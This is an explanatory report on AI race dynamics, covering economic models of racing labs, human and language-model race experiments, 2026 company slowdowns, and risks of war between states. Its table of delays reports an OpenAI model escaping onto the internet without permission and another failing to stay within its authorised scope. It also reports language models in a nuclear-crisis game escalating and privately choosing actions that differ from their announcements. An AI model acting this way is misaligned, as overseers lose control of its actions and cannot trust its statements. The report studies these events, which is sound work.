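The joint payoffs don't determine which region applies. At a hazard of 0.05, pacing is worth more to both firms than racing, 12.5 against 9.1. If α is 0.12 and β is 0.08, the upper cutoff is 0.06, so the firms could still get stuck racing. If α is 0.06 and β is 0.02, the upper cutoff is 0.03 and racing is no longer an equilibrium. The difference α − β is 0.04 in both cases, but a rival's progress harms a firm four times as much in the first.

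Between the cutoffs, each firm would pace if it expected the other to, and neither would then want to break the arrangement, so they mainly need confidence in each other. A public agreement, backed by a shared scientific judgement of where the threshold lies, might give them that confidence. Securing one is a task for the lower rungs of the ladder of authority. The agreement works only if the firms can see each other's progress, so pacing is harder to sustain when a firm hides capabilities until release.

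If the leading firm's capability is already far above the safety threshold, the firm prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. Firms that could have paced themselves in one year may therefore be unable to do so a few years later.

### Separating the prize from the shared danger

A lab might race because it wants to win, or because it bears only part of the danger it creates. The economist Gan (2026) built a model to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. The danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates, and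 a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

One lab also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving a year before a given rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

Gan defines the value of a month as the fall in cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period, when the labs arrive one month later. A common rule delays every lab equally, so it leaves each lab's odds of winning unchanged. The labs lose only by receiving their profits later, which they discount at 0.25% a month. Under a common rule, they therefore accept another month of delay as long as its value is at least 0.25%.

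A lab that slows down alone loses the same 0.25% in delayed profits, plus another 2.5% because its odds of winning fall, for a total of 2.75%. But its slowdown lowers the industry's hazard by only a third as much as a slowdown by all three labs, and its two rivals benefit from the extra safety without slowing down. The value of a month therefore has to be three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before a racing lab will accept the delay.

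In general, a racing lab accepts a month of delay only if the delay is worth at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)*p*, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *p* is the prize's share of everything at stake and κ is the sensitivity of the odds to a head start. The *N* in *Nr* comes from the hazard externality, and the second term comes from the contest for the prize. Gan also calculated what would happen with only one of these forces at work.

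| Situation | Value a month must have before labs accept the delay | Share of compute used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race for the prize and each counts only part of the hazard it creates | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Labs race for the prize but each counts the whole hazard it creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins, but each lab counts only part of the hazard it creates | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
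| A common rule sets the same research share for all | 0.25% | 0.06% | 5.8% |

Racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, while labs under the common rule take 69. The contest seems to account for most of the added risk, since removing it alone closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if the labs already count the whole hazard they create, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%. The contest and the labs' failure to count the whole hazard multiply each other's effects, so neither has a fixed share of the gap. A liability rule that made each lab pay for the danger it imposes on its rivals would correspond to the second row of the table. It would more than halve the risk but leave a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

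These probabilities are assumptions in a scenario, not estimates of the real danger. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also ran the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap, compared with 65% in the baseline, so the hazard externality now matters slightly more than the prize. Gan notes that the median probability of catastrophe in surveys of AI researchers is only 5% to 10%.

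The model doesn't show that real labs race because of the prize. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to explain a race that fast without any contest.

The 69 months also deserve some scepticism. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so it would grow nearly 3,000-fold over that time while the labs used less than a thousandth of it for capability research. Investors seem unlikely to pay for this. A more plausible common rule, limited to delaying arrival by 12 months, leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe in the baseline. Any delay helps only if safety research makes progress during it. If it made none, the labs would spend longer in danger, and even a common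 rule would not slow them down.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

If one of the three labs cuts its research to the 0.06% that the common rule would require, and the others remain free to choose, Gan finds that the rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their compute. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

Most of the shortfall arises because a lab that makes itself safer is still exposed to its rivals' accidents. A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, and each lab contributes a third of it. If one lab almost stopped and its rivals didn't react, a hazard of about 0.94 would remain, enough for a 61% chance of catastrophe.

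A shared promise to slow down doesn't solve this if nobody enforces it. Once all three labs are at the slow pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% a racing lab requires, so each lab would gain by speeding up again.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. It could still make the race safer. If each of the model's three labs raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would respond by racing harder. A safety requirement for all three would lower the risk slightly more than a near-total halt by one of them.

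Within the model, this is good evidence for a rule that binds every competitor, but not yet for a global one. All three of Gan's labs are in the same country, so a national law could bind them. The rule needs to be international only when a foreign developer is close enough to win the prize or cause the catastrophe.

### When a worse disaster deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rivals might not become more careful as the possible disaster gets worse. In the model, two states each decide whether to be the first to deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The AGI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability *q*, and otherwise it causes a disaster that does damage *D* to each state. If the AGI is safe, the state that deploys second gets a share *S* of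 the value.

The leader's expected payoff is (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *q*)*D*, is the same in both, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*q*), however large *D* is.

Suppose the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, a disaster costs each state 200, and the winner takes everything. A state prefers to lead once the AGI is worth more than 12.5, but the leader can expect to gain from deployment only above 62.5. At a value of 50, the leader can expect to lose 10 and the follower 40, so both states would rather lead. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 62.5 the "suicide region". If the cost of disaster doubles to 400, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 112.5, so a worse disaster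 widens the range in which states knowingly deploy at an expected loss.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can preserve the peace and avoid the expected losses from a failed attack, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive. In the AGI race, a state that holds back still suffers if its rival's system goes wrong.

Wanting to avoid a disaster can give a state a reason to race. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If a disaster would cost it 200, the extra 10 percentage points of safety are worth 20. That exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the state would want to deploy first even if the AGI had no economic value. If both states think this way about each other, both have a reason to hurry, and the more a state fears disaster, the stronger its reason.

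Tan's conclusion depends heavily on giving a state that waits the follower's payoff, which assumes that its rival will deploy. If neither state deployed, both would get zero. In the example with a value of 50, zero is better than the leader's expected loss of 10, so a state that expected its rival to wait would want to wait too. The suicide region therefore describes states that assume they cannot influence whether their rival deploys.

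Tan acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon gives a different result: mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. In that model the states choose before the race begins, whereas Tan treats the rival's acceleration as a given. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain. Whether fear of disaster restrains rivals therefore depends largely on whether one side's restraint can change what the other does.

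### Information and the size of the lead

States often have to guess how far along a rival is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies how this uncertainty affects safety. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance and too little into safety. One of the paper's examples is the race for the first nuclear bomb. Manhattan Project physicists feared that Germany was ahead, although the German programme never came close to a weapon.

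States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but those that learn they are close may cut safety drastically to win. On balance, the race is safer when everyone's capabilities are public than when they are private, except when a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory. This qualifies the gloomier result of Armstrong and colleagues, whose model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins.

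A large lead can deter the laggard from taking risks as well as reassure the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that must decide whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off using the technology unless it catches up with the leader. A lead offers less protection between bitter rivals.

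This matters for policies such as export controls on chips, which supporters sometimes defend as a way to give the leading country time for safety work. If the controls double the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's safety level, Δ/*e*, doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. If the controls also double enmity to 1, the safety level stays at 0.4.

A leader could instead offer to share some discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes such a pact. The pact can enforce itself, because both sides are better off if they keep it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is within a certain range. A government that wants such a deal may therefore have limited time to make it.

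### The assumptions that decide the result

All these models assume that a disaster hurts all the competitors. If it hurt only the developer that caused it, each developer would have good reason to be careful whatever its rivals did. Liability is meant to create that incentive. In Tan's model, a penalty of twice *D* for the state that deploys an unsafe AGI would eliminate the suicide region. Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum as security against a global catastrophe, but smaller penalties would help with smaller disasters.

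If a disaster hurt only outsiders, the competitors wouldn't agree to slow down even if an agreement took no effort to negotiate and were perfectly enforceable. The race models are most relevant to disasters that would ruin the competitors too, such as a loss of control over AI systems.

The size of the prize matters just as much. In Gan's baseline case, halving the effect of a head start on a lab's odds of winning lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the probability to 81%. The prize may be fairly small if customers can easily switch to a better model six months later, and enormous if the first developer gains a decisive strategic advantage. Similar parameters appear in models in which the competitors are states, including *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which considers when self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

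Sharing the prize can therefore partly replace a safety rule. In the example where an AGI is 80% likely to be safe and a disaster would cause a loss of 200, guaranteeing the follower about 44% of the prize would remove any reason to deploy before it was in the two states' joint interest. This promise is hard to make credible, since the winner might be powerful enough to break it.

Finally, restraint depends on how quickly rivals can see it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each permanently stop developing a technology. The danger comes only from further development, so if both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep their existing profits. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of disaster. Each firm would then want to stop, provided the other stops too.

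If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by the point where a firm would have no reason to continue once its rival stopped. Either firm can then safely stop first. Competition may still carry the technology further than a monopolist would have taken it. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, neither can count on a prompt response. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, with disaster certain to arrive eventually.

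Better monitoring doesn't always help. When a firm can't be sure that its rival would ever stop, faster detection gives it a reason to wait for proof before stopping, and if both firms wait, neither stops. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and only much faster detection restores it.

When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A firm convinced that its rival will never stop gains nothing by stopping, because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. An inspectorate could tell the firm what its rival was doing, but only a body with the power to halt the rival could give the firm a reason to stop.

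## Whether people, companies and governments behave as the models say

The race models describe players who work out their own interests and act on them. Real people may be more cautious, more reckless, or more inclined to copy each other. Experiments can test this directly, but only with small stakes. AI companies and governments face real stakes, but researchers can't observe what would have happened in 2026 without competition.

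### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online volunteers and had each play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. An Unsafe move also earned more points in that round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a Safe move.

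The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine faced a 40% chance of losing everything.

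When the maximum chance of a setback is 90%, the players face a dilemma. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe can expect 99 points, because that one move wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback. When the maximum is 10%, there is no dilemma, because two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 points each, slightly more than two who always choose Safe.

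The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. On average, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. The results did not support either of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had made before collecting data: that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe.

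The 10% group chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others, but the researchers added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

These results don't fit the simplest theory well. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. A reconstruction of the model with its standard settings predicts Unsafe moves about 99% of the time in the 10% group, 98% in the 60% group and 2% in the 90% group. The participants chose Unsafe less often than predicted at low risk and far more often at high risk. The model comes close to their behaviour only with a large amount of random choice added.

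The best predictor of an Unsafe move was the rival's previous move. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Among players who had just chosen Safe against a Safe rival, each step behind was associated with about a one-third increase in the odds of an Unsafe move. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. All these patterns come from analyses that the researchers hadn't planned in advance, and they don't establish cause.

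If people mostly copy their rivals, one side's visible restraint might spread, but if they mostly fear falling behind, restraint by the leader may only give a rival the chance to overtake.

The experiment also leaves two important parts of the argument untested. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so there was no shared catastrophe or risk imposed on others. Every participant had a rival, so the results can't show how much competition increased risk-taking. They do show that many people will accept a large risk to themselves to get ahead, even when both players could do much better by playing Safe.

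### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compares the human data with the first five rounds of two-player races in the same game, played by seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

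Changing the instructions could matter even more. When the researchers told models to act as an executive with a given attitude to risk, the rate of Unsafe moves was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious. People's attitude to risk, as measured by the gambling task, had almost no relation to how they played.

When companies or governments delegate decisions to AI agents, two with identical incentives could take very different risks because they chose different models or described the job differently. A rule about human decision-makers might not cover these differences at all.

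The study is much weaker evidence about how firms behave. A company that delays a training run has to deal with investors, lawyers and customers, none of whom appear in the game. It also isn't clear that the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race after a move. Larger models would probably do better, but a low rate of Unsafe moves doesn't show that a model weighed the danger and chose to be careful.

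### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic behaved much as the race models predict when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Under the new policy, it would not necessarily stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes every precaution only when its lead is large enough.

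The rest of the year is harder to reconcile with the bleaker models. In July, AI company employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. By 19 August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the frontier was "sort of paused". He compared the situation to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. A yellow flag works because officials enforce it on every driver at once, whereas AI developers, as Siegler noted, had no formal agreement to slow down.

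The main delays that companies announced were these:

| Month | Company | What it held back | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models | Open-ended | An internal model had got onto the internet without permission |
| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
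| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

All three of OpenAI's delays followed trouble with its own models. A company has selfish reasons to stop a system that breaks into other people's computers, including lawsuits and angry governments, so these delays don't show that OpenAI would let competitors gain on it to protect outsiders from a risk it didn't bear itself. They are evidence against the idea that competitors develop AI as fast as they can whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms are more willing to pace themselves when the hazard is higher, fits the delays better.

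Anthropic's delay of pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, is stronger evidence of voluntary restraint. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. But Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time.

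### From one company's restraint to a common rule

In September, Amodei urged developers in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

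Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei and Altman about the need for a slowdown, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. He has the most obvious financial reason to disagree, because Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train new models.

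The White House Accord followed on 29 September. It calls for four layers of control at each of its six signatories: monitoring of what its models can do and whether they pursue the intended goals, an internal team to check that monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. As Gan points out, the accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the results of audits. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

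Gan's finding that the accord doesn't slow the race would also hold for a law containing the same four layers. But the finding follows almost directly from how he applies his model, in which audits can affect safety work but not the pace of research. A real auditor who found a serious fault might delay a project, as OpenAI's internal tests delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, so the accord could still slow particular AI models.

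Two of the signatories asked for stronger measures within about nine weeks. On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay, Amodei published a second essay proposing principles for a federal law. He argued that only legislation could make every company comply. The law would let a regulator block the release of a model that was too dangerous, and would limit how quickly companies use AI to improve AI.

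Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and safeguards that companies must have in place before crossing each new threshold. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI also wanted common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones. This is the reasoning behind a common rule, but UA.News notes that OpenAI didn't explain what role governments should play or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

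Companies that want to agree on a common pace may not be free to do so, because competition authorities could treat a joint slowdown as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. According to Gan, even the accord's promise of regular meetings about safety standards may raise antitrust questions. A government can remove this obstacle without an international body, by exempting the agreement or imposing a common pace itself.

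### How governments use the rival

American officials often cite China as a reason not to limit AI. In May 2025, when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about a pause, he replied that China might not pause too. The Trump administration called its AI strategy that year *Winning the Race*. In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump described a race with adversaries and argued that American companies must be free from cumbersome regulation to win it. He was also sceptical of the September 2026 calls for a slowdown.

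In the race models, a laggard or a narrow leader reasons this way, but this may not be the real motive. Officials who oppose regulation for economic or ideological reasons can use China as a convenient argument. If the administration were convinced that a small lead decides everything, its willingness to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China would be odd. Supporters answer that the sales keep China dependent on American technology.

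The argument has not prevented every limit either. Lotz notes that American states have led on AI regulation, and by August the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before wide release.

Chinese officials tend to cite the United States more as a reason for self-reliance than as a reason against safety rules. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should develop its own AI chips and software. Three months earlier, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Such statements are easy to make, but China has also required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment since 2023, which shows that a government can regulate its developers while trying to catch up with a rival. Those rules deal largely with political content and social stability, so they are only weak evidence of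 restraint about catastrophic risks.

### Whether "arms race" is the right description

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race existed. Such talk encourages governments to see each other as threats and leaves less room for cooperation and for careful debate about how to use the technology. A real race would add further dangers, such as pressure to cut corners on safety.

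Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, objected to the term "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In an arms race, rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Scharre cited an estimate that AI research accounted for less than 1% of the US defence budget in 2020. That figure is old, but companies that sell to businesses and consumers still pay for most frontier development. But Scharre also worried that armed forces might rush poorly tested systems into use, so his objection to the label does little to weaken the safety argument.

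In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence, and thought it cared more about using AI throughout the economy. If American leaders wrongly believe that China is racing, they may speed up and give China a reason to start.

Something similar happened in the Cold War. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was ahead. The United States then deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force in turn.

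Chinese companies fit this account less well. DeepSeek says its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that his company was aiming for artificial superintelligence. A government that isn't racing today could also start once its companies get close to these goals.

The experiments offer only indirect evidence that talking about a race creates one. If people copy what they see a rival do, they might also respond to what they wrongly think it is doing. But Fernández Domingos and Han told every participant that they were competing for "technological supremacy", so their results can't show how much this wording affected participants' behaviour.

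Pham and colleagues varied the story while keeping the payoffs the same. The small Qwen model never chose Unsafe when they presented the game as a technology race, the most competitive-sounding story, but did so up to about a third of the time in other stories. The wording therefore mattered, but the model had also failed the comprehension test, so this is very little evidence of how governments react to speeches.

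Talk of a race is a more plausible cause of racing between states than between companies. The US and Chinese governments often have to guess at each other's intentions, so they can come to believe alarming stories about each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell competing products to the same customers, so they would have reasons to hurry even if nobody had ever used the word "race". Better information might therefore do more to calm governments than companies.

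### How much restraint, and who paid for it

The delays whose length is known lasted weeks. Even the more modest common rule in Gan's model delays every lab by up to 12 months, almost nine times Anthropic's minimum of six weeks. Each company also slowed down with no guarantee that its rivals would do the same.

Slowing down directly disadvantaged the companies that did it. OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position. According to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), Amodei put the usual gap between American frontier companies at only a few months, so a six-week delay could use up much of a lead.

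Gan's model gives a rough idea of the possible commercial effect. If a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, arriving six weeks later lowers those odds by about 10%. Anthropic's actual loss may be smaller, because its other research continues and better security protects its own business.

Investors didn't seem alarmed when Anthropic announced the delay. The company had raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, and its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement. They may have risen for other reasons, since a broker issued a favourable rating and the shares joined an MSCI index that same day. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks a slower race could help AI companies financially, because each improvement in capability costs far more than the last. If he is right, some of this restraint may cost companies less than it appears to,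 especially if rivals slow down too.

After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer initial wait on everyone, of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. This is what the race models predict, since a company should accept a longer delay when its rivals have to wait too. But proposing a law that may never pass requires little sacrifice, so the 14-day wait is better evidence of what Anthropic is willing to give up. Amodei's proposal is also for an American law, so Chinese developers could carry on without waiting.

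## How an AI race could lead to conflict between states

A government that expects its rival to carry on can try to stop the rival instead of racing harder. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country racing towards superintelligence runs three risks at once: its rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of whatever the winner builds. Steps that reduce one of these risks can increase another. For example, an army that hands more decisions to AI may be harder to defeat, but its commanders have less time to catch a mistake.

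An AI race could start a war in at least four ways. A state might attack to stop a rival's AI project, lose confidence that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, rush into a bad decision because it relies on machines, or mistake a cyber intrusion for the start of an attack.

### Attacking before a rival becomes too strong

A preventive attack is one a state launches because it expects to be weaker later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how this can happen even when both sides know war is wasteful. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing can hold it to the promise. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

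Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each period, such as territory or influence. One of them has a 60% chance of winning all of it for good if it fights now, but only a 20% chance once its rival has advanced AI. War costs each side 0.1 per period, and each state values the next period at 0.9 of the present one. For the declining state, war now is worth

(0.6 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

If the declining state waits, the most it can get in the current period is 1. After that, its rival only has to offer what the weakened state could get by fighting, which is (0.2 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 1, or 0.9 in today's terms. Peace is worth at most 1.9 to the declining state, less than attacking now, so it attacks.

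Both states would do better under a permanent split of 55% to 45% in the declining state's favour than by going to war. The split would be worth 5.5 to the declining state and 4.5 to its rival, while war is worth 5 and 3. But once the balance had shifted, the rival could cut the declining state's share to 10% without provoking a war, and both states know this in advance.

The speed of the shift matters more than its size. With these costs, war becomes the better choice for the declining state if its chance of victory drops by more than about 5.6 percentage points in a single period. If that chance fell by five points a period for eight periods, it would still go from 60% to 20%, but the rival could always offer enough to keep the peace. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, would shift power far more suddenly than a new shipyard or a growing economy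 does. This gives governments a reason to pace AI development that is unrelated to safety research.

The declining state also has less reason to fight if war would do it more damage. If war reduced its payoff by 0.5 per period, fighting would be worth only 1, no more than it could get from a single period of peace. War between two nuclear powers would probably do far more damage than that, which is the main reason to doubt that the United States or China would bomb the other's data centres.

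Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not be enough to destroy the programme. History offers some support for these doubts. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but held back even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq was a much weaker opponent.

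But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A race would raise the stakes in a dispute that could already lead to war.

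The risk that a lagging state will attack complicates the case for building a large lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should get well ahead and then use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan seems to assume China would not attack before the United States gained that lead. The race models in which a large lead makes the leader more careful leave out the possibility of an attack, because they allow the laggard only to compete or give up.

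Warnings about superintelligence can also raise the risk of war. If a government comes to believe that the first superintelligence will decide everything, it may become more careful with its own projects but also more willing to attack someone else's. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible will neglect the danger of losing control, but it has no reason to start a war over the technology.

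### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons deter war only if enough of them would survive a surprise attack to strike back. Submarines are the most secure part of most arsenals because they are hard to find. Some analysts fear that AI could locate them by combining faint signals from many sensors. They also worry that AI could track mobile missile launchers, run a nearly perfect missile defence or help hackers disable the systems that carry launch orders.

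Fearon doubts that this would work, arguing that states could respond with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Seawater gives submarines some protection because it absorbs radio waves and most light within a short distance, so hunters have to rely largely on sound. AI can extract more information from a recording, but it can't recover a sound that never reached the microphone. The defender can also use AI, for example to design quieter submarines or more convincing decoys.

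An attacker would also have to succeed almost completely. If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 35%. A single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but one breakthrough in detection might expose the whole fleet at once.

Disabling the command system might not be enough either. Every British prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, so a hacker who cut off all communication with London would not remove the threat of retaliation.

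Leaders act on what they believe, even though the technical doubts are strong. If Chinese leaders thought that the United States might soon be able to track their submarines, they could prepare to launch as soon as their sensors reported incoming missiles. A false alarm would then be much more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that, in crises generally, even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make a state quick to attack.

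### Decisions that leave people too little time

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. AI could help an officer in his position by checking the warning against other evidence. But it could also leave the officer less time to decide, if each side feels obliged to match the other in using AI to move forces faster.

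Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever a machine recommends, but he acknowledged that analysts still lack concrete scenarios for how an AI error could trigger or escalate a war.

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in such crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

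The models could choose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
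|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

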